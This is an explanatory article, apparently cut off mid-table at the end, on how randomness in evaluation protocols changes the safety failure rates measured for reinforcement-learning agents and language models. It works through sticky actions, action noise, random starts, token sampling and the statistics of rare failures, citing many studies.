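# How randomness in evaluation protocols changes measured safety failure rates

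## What is a failure rate, and where does randomness enter it?

In the safety testing of AI systems, a failure rate is the average probability that one run of the system ends in an outcome the tester has defined as unsafe. Kaur (2026) notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before deploying a new model, and that regulators have begun to treat them as the main evidence for oversight decisions. The rates in those evaluations depend on both the system and the evaluation protocol, the procedures the tester uses to set up, run and score each trial. Much of any protocol concerns randomness, and testers differ in how much they allow.

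A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that acts in an environment step by step. At each step it observes the current state and picks an action, and the environment responds with a new state and a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent towards actions that bring more reward. A run from a starting state to an end is called an episode, and a failure is some event within it. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested a simulated racing car and a simulated human body that was rewarded for standing up. The car failed if it hit a wall, and the body failed if its head dropped below a set height.

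A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and produces an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. Raising a setting called temperature makes these probabilities more even, while lowering it concentrates them on the most likely tokens. At temperature 0, called greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable token. A run is one answer, which a judge, usually another model, labels as safe or unsafe.

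That decision needs a cut-off. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used a judge that scores answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counted 0.75 or more as harmful. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) sorted answers to harmful requests into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. Of Llama 3.1 8B's answers, 83.1% were refusals, 10.9% were partial answers and 5.9% were full compliance, so its failure rate is 5.9% if only full compliance counts and 16.8% if partial answers count too.

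### An average over two things

The tester chooses the conditions of a run, such as the state an agent starts from or the wording of a prompt. Randomness enters during the run, through noise on the agent's actions or random sampling of tokens. The failure rate is an average over both the conditions and this randomness. Uesato and colleagues write it as p = E[c(X, Z)], where X stands for the conditions, Z for everything random inside the run, and c is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

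A model's failure rate can depend heavily on the test conditions. Suppose a chatbot gives an unsafe answer to a blunt request for a dangerous recipe 0.2% of the time, and to the same request framed as fiction 4% of the time. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its failure rate is (0.2% + 4%)/2 = 2.1%. If nine requests in ten are blunt, the same chatbot's rate is 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 4% = 0.58%. Kaur concludes more generally that a harm rate is a joint property of the model, the method of eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and the sampling method.

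Randomness can enter at seven places:

- Training seed: the number that starts the random-number generator in training, so that one recipe can yield different systems.
- Starting state: where and how an episode begins.
- Action noise: random changes to the agent's actions, or to their effects, during an episode.
- Prompt wording: which of many phrasings of the same request the model receives.
- Token sampling: the random draw of each token in an answer.
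- Hardware: small differences in arithmetic, which can tip the choice between two nearly equal tokens.
- Judge: the choice of judge, and any variation in its labels when it grades the same answer twice.

Hardware is the source of randomness that testers most easily overlook, since greedy decoding looks as if it should give the same answer every time. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns that outputs vary even at temperature zero, for instance because providers batch requests. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites measurements in which infrastructure alone gave accuracy scores a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points at temperature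 zero.

### Why testers add randomness, and why they remove it

If an agent always picks the same action in the same state, and a noiseless environment always starts from the same state, every episode will be identical, so a thousand episodes provide no more information than one. The agent may also have memorised a sequence of actions that works from that starting state but not from nearby ones. Random starts and action noise put it in situations it has not practised.

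Uesato and colleagues used one search method that restarted a trained agent from every starting condition that had led to a failure during training. The method found no failures for one of the humanoid agents, so they had to go back to random starts to find any. Their explanation is that an agent can learn to handle the particular cases it trained on and still fail in other ways.

Testers also add randomness because real use varies. People phrase the same request in many ways, and most chatbots do not run at temperature 0. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to match the conditions of use as far as practical. Its guidance mainly covers capability tests and excludes adversarial safety testing, but the same reasoning applies there.

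The argument for removing randomness is that it makes results easier to repeat. If the failure rate moves after a developer changes a model, they want to know that the change caused it, not a different draw of tokens. A fixed seed and greedy decoding both help, but they are not equivalent. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that averaging over many answers or fixing the seed doesn't change the expected score, whereas the other usual ways of reducing noise, such as lowering the temperature, do.

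The simplest case is a prompt with two possible one-token answers, one of them unsafe. Greedy decoding never produces the unsafe token if its probability is 30% and always produces it if its probability is 60%. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) therefore advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, unless the lower temperature is itself being studied.

### Which rate does the tester want to know?

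The target rate is the failure rate under the conditions one wants to know about. A protocol understates failures when its measured rate is below the target rate, and overstates them when its measured rate is above it. People often have one of three targets in mind, and these can differ by orders of magnitude for the same system.

Risk per use is the probability that one ordinary use ends in a failure, averaged over the conditions users actually face. It suits questions such as how often a customer will get a harmful answer.

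For someone who asks repeatedly, the risk is the probability of at least one failure in k tries. If a single prompt has failure probability p on each independent try, this risk is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.1%, a user who regenerates the answer 100 times has a 9.5% chance of seeing at least one unsafe answer. The matching statistic for a whole test set is the any-failure rate at k, the share of prompts with at least one unsafe answer among k. Ordinary tests are unlikely to detect this risk when p is very small. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of unsafe outputs with a probability of one in a million, which a tester who draws ten answers per prompt will almost surely not see.

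Risk across a whole deployment is the probability that at least one of the n queries a system receives ends in a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls this aggregate risk and computes it as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where each p is the failure probability of one query. It is the relevant figure for harms so serious that even one case is unacceptable.

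Jones and colleagues give two separate reasons why an evaluation can miss failures that later turn up in deployment. The test queries may be unlike the real ones. But even if they come from the same source, there are far fewer of them: hundreds or thousands, against billions a day for a widely used model. A failure probability of one in a million per query shows the gap. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of turning up a failure. A deployment with a million queries a day will produce one failure a day on average, and the chance of at least one on any given day is 63%. (A footnote by Angell and colleagues treats the expected count as if it were that probability; the two agree only when both are small.)

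A test that finds a true failure rate of 0.1% per answer may accurately measure the risk per use but miss most of the risk to a user who keeps asking. A test built from prompts that experts wrote to break the model may be a fair guide to attacks but overstate the failures ordinary users will see. Neither protocol is wrong in itself, but its result can mislead people who use it to answer a different question.

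### What zero failures can rule out

A protocol can also match the target exactly and still yield a failure rate of zero by chance. The humanoid agent that Uesato and colleagues describe failed about once in 110,000 episodes. A test of 1,000 episodes drawn at random from the target conditions would show no failures about 99% of the time.

If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. The standard 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance is 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, the bound is about 3/n. A test with no failures in 300 runs is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1%, and one with no failures in 3,000 runs with a rate of up to about 0.1%.

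Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30 and also raises the question of how thorough the methods for detecting the effect were. That question applies equally to AI, because a judge that misses unsafe answers will record no failures at any sample size.

The rule also shows in advance how many trials a claim requires. According to Kaur, ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 299 prompts, and 520 prompts without a failure, the size of the AdvBench test set, give an upper bound of 0.57%. For the humanoid agent, 300,000 random episodes would still leave a 6.5% chance of seeing no failure. Uesato and colleagues observe that a 95% chance of seeing at least one would require more than 300,000 episodes, and so more than the agent needed for its entire training.

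A clean result on 520 prompts is still good evidence about common failures, but it is almost no evidence about rare ones. Kaur calculates how far 520 prompts without a failure should shift the odds between a given failure rate and half that rate. The odds move about 14-fold towards the lower rate when the choice is between 1% and 0.5%, but only 1.3-fold when it is between 0.1% and 0.05%.

### Why more runs are sometimes no help

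The 3/n bound assumes that runs are independent and drawn from the conditions of interest. Three hundred answers to one prompt meet that assumption only if that prompt is the only one of interest. Runs usually come in groups that share, for example, a wording or a training seed, so the number of groups matters separately from the number of runs.

Take m groups chosen at random, with n runs in each. Let B be the between-group variance, which measures how much the failure probability differs from group to group, and let W be the within-group variance, the average of p(1 − p) over the groups. The variance of the estimated failure rate is then

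B/m + W/(mn).

Extra runs in each group shrink W/(mn). They do nothing to B/m, which falls only when the tester adds groups.

For a worked case, let half of all wordings of a request never produce an unsafe answer and the other half produce one 10% of the time. The true average is 5%, B is 0.05² = 0.0025, and W is half of 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.045. The standard error, the square root of the variance, is the typical size of the error in the estimate:

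| Wordings (m) | Runs per wording (n) | Total runs | B/m | W/(mn) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.0025 | 0.00045 | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 0.000625 | 0.00045 | 3.3 points |
| 4 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 0.000625 | 0.0000045 | 2.5 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.000025 | 0.00045 | 2.2 points |

Running each of 100 wordings once gives a better estimate of the failure rate than 10,000 runs spread over four wordings. An analyst who treated those 10,000 runs as independent would compute a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, less than a tenth of the true value.

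Miller derives the formula with test questions as the groups and repeated answers as the runs. In an example with question difficulty spread evenly from 0 to 1, two answers per question instead of one cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of repeats could cut it by more than two thirds. Messing extends the idea to several kinds of group at once, with one term for prompts, divided by the number of prompts, and another for judges, divided by the number of judges. In applications to safety ratings and political ideology, standard errors calculated without those terms were 53–70% too small.

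Whether B/m belongs in the error depends on the target. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. If the target is only the fixed set, differences between questions add no uncertainty, and repeats are enough. Wang's example is a driving theory test whose questions are public. The same distinction applies to training seeds. A company that ships one trained agent needs that agent's failure rate, regardless of how other agents from the same recipe turned out, but a researcher who claims that the recipe is safe has to train several.

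## What do sticky actions and other action noise do to an agent's failure rate?

Most of what researchers know about testing agents with action noise comes from the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), a suite of dozens of Atari 2600 games. The agent sees the screen, chooses joystick actions and earns points, and researchers usually report its average score.

The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, explain how programmers worked around this. The games advanced one step through a fixed sequence of numbers each frame, even on the title screen, so the moment a person pressed start determined where in the sequence play began. A program that starts at the same moment and makes the same moves every time gets the same game.

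### An agent that memorises

In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) describe the Brute, a program that some of them designed to exploit games in which the same sequence of actions always leads to the same result. The Brute keeps a tree of every sequence it has tried, with the points each one earned. One trial gives a sequence's exact value, so the Brute replays the best sequence so far, with an occasional random action to look for a better one. It learns nothing about situations it has not met, but in an earlier comparison it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

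In a more recent case, *Frog Soup* (2025), a search program copied the state of the game Frogger at every frame and tried each of the five moves from there. The results suggest that an agent could score 32 to 36 points by following a memorised path.

If an agent like this has memorised a route that happens to avoid every hazard, a safety test without noise will record no failures, however many episodes it runs.

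### The sticky-action rule

Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions as the standard remedy. At each time step, there is a probability s, called the stickiness, that the environment repeats the last action it carried out instead of the agent's new one. They set s to 0.25. The Farama Foundation, which now maintains ALE, says in its *Environment Specifications* that this was the highest value at which human play-testers noticed no lag.

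If an agent switches to a new action and keeps asking for it, the old action repeats exactly k times with probability s^k(1 − s). That is k repeats in a row, followed by a step on which the new action gets through. With s = 0.25, the chance is 75% for no repeats, 18.75% for one and 4.7% for two. (The paper has the factors the other way round, as (1 − s)^k s. That would give a new action only a 25% chance of taking effect at once, which contradicts the rule.)

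Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with two methods that learn to respond to the screen. DQN trains a neural network on the screen images, and Sarsa(λ) learns from features of the screen that researchers designed by hand. The table gives average scores without noise and with a stickiness of 0.25:

| Game | Brute | Sarsa(λ) | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
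| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute lost 96% of its score in Asterix and at least 60% in every other game. DQN lost 11% in Asterix and stayed within 3% of its noiseless score in the other games. Machado and colleagues conclude that stickiness substantially affects only the Brute. This slightly understates the effect on Sarsa(λ), which lost between 10% and 19% in four of the five games.

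These scores come from the last 100 episodes of training, and the agents in the sticky condition had trained with sticky actions from the start. The Brute's collapse in score therefore shows that it cannot learn a good action sequence when actions are sticky. The scores do not measure how a Brute trained without noise would perform if noise were added afterward.

### What a lower score implies about safety

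A lower score does not necessarily mean more failures. DQN's lower score in Asterix could come from losing lives sooner, or from collecting fewer points in a life of the same length. An agent could also keep its score while taking more risks. In many Atari games, an episode ends only when the player has lost every life, so almost every episode would include a lost life with or without noise. To measure the effect of noise on failures, a tester would need to define failure as a more specific event or count failures per minute of play.

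*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe and Kroening, 2021) specifies 43 safety properties of that kind, such as not letting the gun overheat in the game Assault, and checks whether well-known trained agents satisfy them. Safety and reward were fairly well correlated (0.69). But every agent violated 24 of the properties, including some that looked easy, and only four held for every agent. The tests varied only the number of idle steps before play began, so they don't show how many more violations sticky actions would cause.

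The results in the table are good evidence that sticky actions expose memorisation. They do not show whether sticky actions raise or lower the rate of a given failure, which depends on where the hazards are and how the noise moves the agent.

### The same amount of noise can cause very different failures

In this example, an agent can move up, down, left or right on a grid with a cliff along one side. In every case, the environment replaces the agent's chosen move with probability 0.25. Under uniformly random action noise, the replacement is drawn at random from all four moves. Under sticky actions, it is the previous move.

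Suppose the agent walks along the edge for ten steps and, for simplicity, that every step starts on the edge row, even if an earlier slip took the agent away from it. Under uniform noise, the chance of a fall on each step is 0.25 × 1/4 = 6.25%, since only one of the four moves leads over the edge. Over ten steps, the chance of at least one fall is 1 − 0.9375^10, or about 48%. With sticky actions it is 0%, because the previous move was also along the edge and repeating it doesn't cause a fall.

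Now suppose the agent walks straight towards the cliff and turns when it reaches the last safe cell. Sticky actions repeat the step forward 25% of the time, and the agent falls. Uniform noise sends it over only when it replaces the turn with a forward move, which again has a probability of 6.25%.

| Noise, with probability 0.25 | Ten steps along the edge | Turn on the last safe cell |
|---|---|---|
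| None | 0% | 0% |
| Uniformly random | 48% | 6% |
| Sticky | 0% | 25% |

Uniform noise raises the failure rate of agents that spend time close to a hazard, while sticky actions raise it for agents that change course late. A tester who used only sticky actions would therefore rate the edge-walker as perfectly safe, and one who used only uniform noise would miss most of the danger in turning late. An agent can reduce the risk from sticky actions by turning earlier. If it turns one cell earlier, it falls only when the old move repeats twice in a row, which happens 6% of the time. Turning two cells earlier lowers the risk to 1.6%.

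Machado and colleagues make a similar comparison with the game Q\*bert, whose character hops around a pyramid of cubes and loses a life by jumping off. Under uniform noise, a single random hop near the side can be fatal. Under sticky actions, the agent can switch to doing nothing before it lands on an edge cube, and the old hop will probably have stopped repeating by the time it could carry the character off the pyramid.

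With a random delay, the environment draws a waiting time and repeats the old action until that time is up, whatever the agent chooses. A character that lands on an edge is therefore more likely to keep moving and fall than it would be under sticky actions. Machado and colleagues base this argument on the rules of the game rather than a count of lost lives, but a simple calculation supports it. Suppose a delay begins on 25% of moves and lasts three steps. An agent that needs to stop within three steps will fail to do so 25% of the time. Under sticky actions, with a separate 25% chance of repeating the old action at each step, it will fail 0.25³, or 1.6%, of the time.

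Random frame skips hold each action for a random number of frames. In older versions of the Atari environments, the number was 2, 3 or 4, each equally likely. A new action always takes effect at once, but the agent cannot react to anything until the current action ends. Suppose the last safe position is three frames' travel away and the agent takes one more step towards it. One time in three, the step lasts four frames and carries the agent past that position.

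Giacobbe and Kroening point out that random frame skips have a fixed maximum, while sticky actions can in theory repeat a move any number of times. If an agent never steps forward with less than four frames of room before the edge, a random frame skip between 2 and 4 will never make it fall. But if stickiness applies on every frame, an agent that turns with four frames of room still falls when the old move repeats five times, which happens about once in 1,000 approaches. A test with bounded noise can therefore show no failures for an agent that would occasionally fail under noise with a longer tail.

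### Per frame or per decision

The 25% risk of the late turn assumes that a repeat uses up the agent's whole move, which it usually doesn't in Atari tests. Most agents choose an action once every four frames, and the environment applies that choice to all four, a practice called frame skipping. ALE applies stickiness to each frame separately. Once the new action takes effect on one frame, it becomes the previous action, so further repeats make no difference until the agent chooses again.

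For an agent that changes its action, the number of old frames in the next four is therefore:

| Frames on which the old action continues | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 1 | 18.75% |
| 2 | 4.69% |
| 3 | 1.17% |
| 4 (the whole decision) | 0.39% |

The previous action replaces the agent's choice on all four frames of a decision with probability 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%. If a fall takes four full frames of forward movement, the risk of falling when the agent turns on the last safe cell drops from 25% to 0.4%, a factor of 64, with the stickiness still at 0.25. If one extra frame is enough for a fall, the risk is 25% again.

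Default stickiness varies across current Atari software, so two testers who both accept the defaults can run the same game, one with noise and one without. The Farama Foundation's *Environments* lists a four-frame skip and a stickiness of 0.25 for the recommended "v5" games, but a stickiness of zero for the popular "NoFrameskip-v4" games. Stickiness also defaults to zero in ALE's faster interface for running many games in parallel, according to the Farama Foundation's *ALE Vector Environment Guide*, and in the Atari environment described in Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*.

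Gymnasium, a general library of environments for reinforcement learning, has a separate add-on called StickyAction. The code in the Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.stateful_action* draws one random number each time the agent acts. If a tester puts this add-on around an Atari game that already skips four frames internally, a repeat replaces the agent's chosen action for all four frames, which happens 25% of the time. With a v5 game, this adds to the game's own stickiness. The documentation of PettingZoo, the Farama Foundation's library for environments with several agents, applies stickiness before the frame skip, so each frame gets its own random draw. Swapping those two lines of code, so that stickiness comes after the frame skip, would raise the chance of losing a whole decision from 0.4% to 25%.

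Since version 1.1.0, StickyAction can also hold an old action for several steps once a repeat begins. The agent can't cancel the repeat by choosing another action, so this option makes the add-on behave like the random delays that Machado and colleagues were trying to avoid. A report that gives only "sticky actions, 0.25" leaves out how long repeats last, which a reader needs to know to interpret a failure rate.

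### Noise in testing and noise in training

Action noise changes the measurement if it is added during testing and the agent itself if it is added during training. Hausknecht and Stone separated these effects using HyperNEAT, a method that evolves neural networks, to produce two agents for 61 Atari games. One agent evolved without noise and had memorised sequences of actions. The other evolved with a random action on 0.5% of frames. The noise-trained agent scored lower without noise but tolerated noise better.

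They then tested both agents under several kinds of noise. Replacing as few as 0.5% of actions with random ones derailed the memorising agent. Repeating the last action hurt it just as much, but had very little effect on the noise-trained agent. Hausknecht and Stone preferred repeated actions because they wanted noise that penalises memorisation without affecting other agents.

An agent can do badly under unfamiliar noise even if it hasn't memorised a sequence of actions. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained three agents to play Breakout without sticky actions, then tested them at a stickiness of 0.25, where they lost between 41% and 93% of their reward. These agents did respond to the screen, and the parts of their networks that carried the relevant information stayed much the same under noise. Norton attributes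 the loss to the agents having tuned their choices to an environment where actions always take effect. Agents trained with a fixed stickiness of 0.25 failed to learn Breakout at all, but starting at zero and raising the stickiness as the agent improved did work.

The cliff-walking example in Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* shows how training noise can make an agent choose a safer route. The agent has to cross a grid beside a cliff, and on 10% of steps it explores by choosing one of the four moves at random. One learning method, Q-learning, values each move as if the agent will act perfectly afterwards, so it learns the shortest path, which runs along the cliff edge. Another method, Sarsa, values each move according to what the agent actually does next, including its random moves, and learns a longer path away from the cliff.

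With exploration on, the edge-walker has a 2.5% chance of falling on each step, or about a 22% chance over the ten cells beside the cliff. It never falls with exploration off, so its measured failure rate depends on whether the tester leaves the exploration noise on. If the finished agent will not explore in use, its correct failure rate is 0%, and a test with exploration overstates its failures.

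Researchers disagree about whether training and testing should share the same noise. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, argue that they should, because that is closer to realistic tasks. They were responding to the developers of Go-Explore, who wanted separate benchmarks for agents trained with and without noise. The Go-Explore algorithm had set a record on a famously hard game after training without noise. For a safety test, it matters more that the noise in the test matches the noise in use. A developer can train an agent in a noiseless simulator if the agent then does well under realistic noise.

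Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow, a successor of DQN, under the rules that Machado and colleagues recommend, and its median score fell from 4.20% to 2.61% of the human world record. The drop can't be attributed to sticky actions alone, because the new rules also removed a signal that the agent had lost a life and gave it more actions to choose from.

### Safety violations under action noise

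Work on robots comes closer to measuring failure rates directly. Robots usually have continuous controls, such as the force on each joint, so researchers add a small random amount to every action instead of replacing or repeating it. They typically draw this amount from a Gaussian distribution, whose standard deviation sets the strength of the noise.

*SafeExplorer* (2026) has one of the few sets of results that count a safety failure at several noise levels. The agent controls HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and a recovery controller takes over when the runner is in danger. For each noise level, the researchers trained new agents from ten seeds:

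| Standard deviation of the noise | Reward | Falls (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,609 | 164 ± 211 |
| 0.05 | 4,212 | 182 ± 267 |
| 0.10 | 2,813 | 388 ± 329 |
| 0.20 | 1,863 | 1,659 ± 1,807 |

The mean number of falls barely changes at a noise level of 0.05, more than doubles at 0.10 and is ten times the noiseless figure at 0.20. The rise of 224 falls at 0.10 is only suggestive because results vary so much between seeds. It is about 1.8 standard errors if the groups are independent. A plausible explanation for the jump at 0.20 is that the noise is about as large as the corrections the recovery controller makes to prevent falls, so it can overwhelm them. The researchers left 0.20 out of their main table as a known failure outside the method's intended range, so the table doesn't show how sharply falls increase beyond 0.10.

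Because each noise level has its own agents, these figures combine the effect of noise on learning with its effect on the trained agent's behavior. They don't measure how often an agent trained without noise would fall if a motor became unreliable. That would require testing the same trained agents at all four levels.

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every action, on a scale from −1 to 1, in both training and evaluation. In some of its tasks, a violation is a step on which a simulated robot exceeds a speed limit. Constant noise suits the researchers' aim of testing how well agents manage risk when outcomes are uncertain. But they included no noiseless condition, so readers can't tell how many of the violations come from the noise.

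### Does the noise charge agents with failures they would not cause?

Hausknecht and Stone state that any forced randomness that does not come from the environment will necessarily make an agent perform worse. If the deployed system carries out commands exactly, a noisy test counts failures that no user would see. For example, the edge-walker would never fall in such a system, but uniform noise at 0.25 gives it a failure rate of 48%.

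Stickiness does not necessarily lower scores, however. DQN scored slightly higher with it in two of the five games, although those differences are small enough to be chance. Machado and colleagues also note that Atari agents tend to score better when they take an occasional random action than when they always take the one they rate highest. One likely reason is that a random action can free an agent from a loop. Noise can therefore hide failures as well. For example, if a delivery robot sometimes gets stuck against a door frame and blocks the corridor, random movements in the test may free it, but without them in a real building it would stay stuck.

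People usually defend noisy tests on the grounds that real machines do not carry out commands exactly. The benchmark in *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) includes a module that alters an agent's actions before they take effect, to represent inaccurate execution and malfunctions. Delay is another common fault. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), delayed actions or outdated measurements can make a controller overshoot and break safety constraints even when its ordinary performance is acceptable.

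Some delay comes from the agent itself, since a large model takes time to choose an action and the robot has to keep moving in the meantime. *Learning to Act While Waiting* (2026) trains robot policies to allow for this by treating the actions already under way as fixed and choosing only what comes after them. Its theoretical results also imply that even an agent that has learned the exact value of every sequence of actions cannot act as well with the delay as without it. If the delay is present in use, the failures it causes belong in the target rate, whether or not the agent is at fault.

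This defence justifies only noise that resembles the machine's own faults. Motors often fall a little short of a command but rarely do something unrelated to it, so uniform noise is a poor model of most motors. Sticky actions look more like lag, but the lag in Atari tests is tiny. At a stickiness of 0.25, the old action continues for a third of a frame on average, or about 6 milliseconds at 60 frames a second.

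Unlike a fixed lag, sticky actions also delay commands by a random amount. An agent can learn to handle a constant two-step lag by turning two steps early and never fall, but under sticky actions no margin brings the risk to zero. A sticky-action test will therefore tend to overstate the failures of an agent that has learned to compensate for a machine's short, constant lag. If the machine instead occasionally freezes for half a second, or 30 frames, the test will leave out most of the danger, because 30 repeated frames in a row almost never occur at a stickiness of 0.25.

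The strength of the noise matters as much as its type. The edge-walker's risk over ten steps is 48% if the machine makes a uniformly random move on 25% of steps, about 12% if it does so on 5%, and 2.5% if it does so on 1%. A tester who has measured how often the real machine slips can use that rate. Otherwise, the tester can report the failure rate at several noise levels, including zero.

Reporting results both with and without sticky actions takes little extra effort. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) tests how agents cope when a game's graphics or rules change. It turns sticky actions off to separate the effects of these changes from those of action noise, but also reports results with sticky actions on to check robustness to noise.

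## Do random starts reveal failures or leave them hidden?

Action noise disturbs an agent throughout an episode, while a random start changes only the opening and then leaves the agent in full control of its actions. That makes a random start a gentler test, since nobody can blame noise for the agent's mistakes. But it can only reveal failures that depend on what the tester chose to vary.

### Three kinds of random start

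In a no-op start, the agent does nothing for a random number of steps, usually between 0 and 30, before it takes over. This shifts the timing of the game, so one fixed sequence of moves no longer fits every episode. Machado and colleagues point out that everything after the start remains deterministic and that programs like the Brute, which replay memorised sequences, still do well. Such programs only have to memorise one sequence per start. The effect varies between games, and idle steps have no effect in Freeway.

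In a human start, the agent takes over partway through a game that a person has played. This puts it in a much wider range of situations, but the game is still deterministic from then on. Machado and colleagues add that it is hard to choose meaningful starting points without introducing the researcher's bias, and that scores from different points aren't comparable. For example, an agent can score 21 points in a full game of Pong, but not if it takes over late.

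Late starts can also hide failures, because they leave less time for anything to go wrong. An agent with a 1% risk of failure per minute will fail in 9.6% of ten-minute games, but in only 2% of games that it joins with two minutes left.

With procedural generation, a program builds a new level for each episode. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced a well-known example, CoinRun, in which the agent starts at the far left of a level and has to avoid obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Each seed fully determines a distinct level. The generator still holds some things constant, such as the coin's position in CoinRun.

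### A thousand runs of 31 episodes

Suppose a game is deterministic, the agent always takes the action it rates highest, and each episode begins with 0 to 30 idle steps. Then only 31 different episodes are possible. A tester who runs 1,000 episodes will see each one about 32 times and learn no more than by running each once.

The failure rate over these starts has to be a multiple of 1/31, or about 3.2 percentage points, so it can't be 1%. If the agent fails from exactly one start, its failure rate is 3.2%, and if a developer fixes that case, the rate drops to zero.

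For 32 failures in 1,000 runs, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.56 points, which is wrong whether the tester wants the failure rate for these 31 starts alone or for a wider range of situations. Running each of the 31 starts once gives their exact failure rate, so the standard error is zero. If the starts stand in for a wider range of situations, the sample size is 31 and the standard error is 3.2 points, almost six times what the formula gives.

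A result with no failures is just as easy to misread. If 1,000 independent runs produced no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.3%, but with only 31 different episodes the bound is 9.2%. Even 9.2% is optimistic, because the calculation treats the starts as independent. If each idle step lasts one frame, the first and last starts are only half a second apart, so many of the starts will be nearly identical.

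Procedurally generated levels have a milder form of the same problem. ProcGen, a suite of games that includes CoinRun, picks a new random set of test levels for each evaluation unless the tester fixes the seed. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared two agent designs on three such sets in the game Heist. The difference between their scores was statistically significant on one set (p = 0.028) and far from significant on another (p = 0.27), although the agents were the same.

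The count of 31 also depends on the agent being deterministic. Many agents compute a probability for each action, and the tester can have the agent either sample from these probabilities or always take the most probable action. If the agent samples, two episodes from the same start can differ, and 1,000 episodes can reveal more than 31 episodes would.

Whether an agent samples its actions or always takes the most probable one can change its failure rate a great deal. In Heist, Keshari's agents failed to complete about 71% of unfamiliar levels when they sampled their actions and about 95% when they always took the most probable one. A program that pressed buttons at random failed on 68%, so neither version had learned anything that clearly helped on new levels. In another game, Fruitbot, always taking the most probable action gave better scores.

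A tester who removes this randomness to make runs repeatable may therefore test a different agent from the one in use. Keshari checked the code of eleven earlier projects that tested agents on unfamiliar levels. All eleven drew actions at random for agents of this kind, nine of them without an explicit setting in the test code.

### Running every start

When there are only about 30 starts, a tester can run them all. Giacobbe and colleagues did this for seven trained Atari agents, built with five learning methods (A3C, Ape-X, DQN, IQN and Rainbow). They ran each agent from 30 starts, with 0 to 29 idle steps, and followed every run to its end. A program checked the life counter, the score and the screen pixels for violations of the 43 safety properties. An agent satisfied a property only if none of its 30 runs violated it.

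Of the 301 combinations of agent and property, 72 (24%) passed. Excluding the 24 properties that every agent violated and the four that every agent satisfied, 44 of the remaining 105 combinations passed. IQN had the most safe runs, but no method reached 50%. Even two versions of DQN from different software libraries differed noticeably.

Many of the violations looked avoidable. Giacobbe and colleagues call a property shallow if an agent could always have prevented a violation by acting differently within the last 10 frames. Keeping the gun from overheating in Assault is one example, since the agent only has to stop firing. Three shallow properties failed for at least one agent, and one failed for all of them. By contrast, three of the four properties that every agent satisfied were needed to reach even 10% of a human score, which suggests that the agents learned the kinds of safety that earned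 points.

For most combinations, either all 30 runs were safe or none were. Giacobbe and colleagues take this as evidence that their properties are insensitive to the randomness of the starts. Another possible reason is that runs lasted up to five minutes and a single violation made the whole run unsafe. If an agent has a 10% chance of a violation in every ten seconds of play, 96% of five-minute runs will contain at least one, so nearly every start will look unsafe.

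This may also explain why the paper concludes that most agents satisfy most of the properties most of the time, even though the pass rate is 24%. The two are hard to reconcile unless "most of the time" refers to moments of play instead of whole runs.

For the all-or-nothing combinations, a single random start would have given the same answer as 30. DQN violated at least 26 of the 43 properties from every start, and IQN at least 21. But a few combinations fell in between, including some difficult properties that held in most runs and failed in the rest. These are the violations that a small random sample is likely to miss:

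| Unsafe starts out of 30 | Chance of missing them all in 5 random episodes | In 10 | In 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 71% | 36% |
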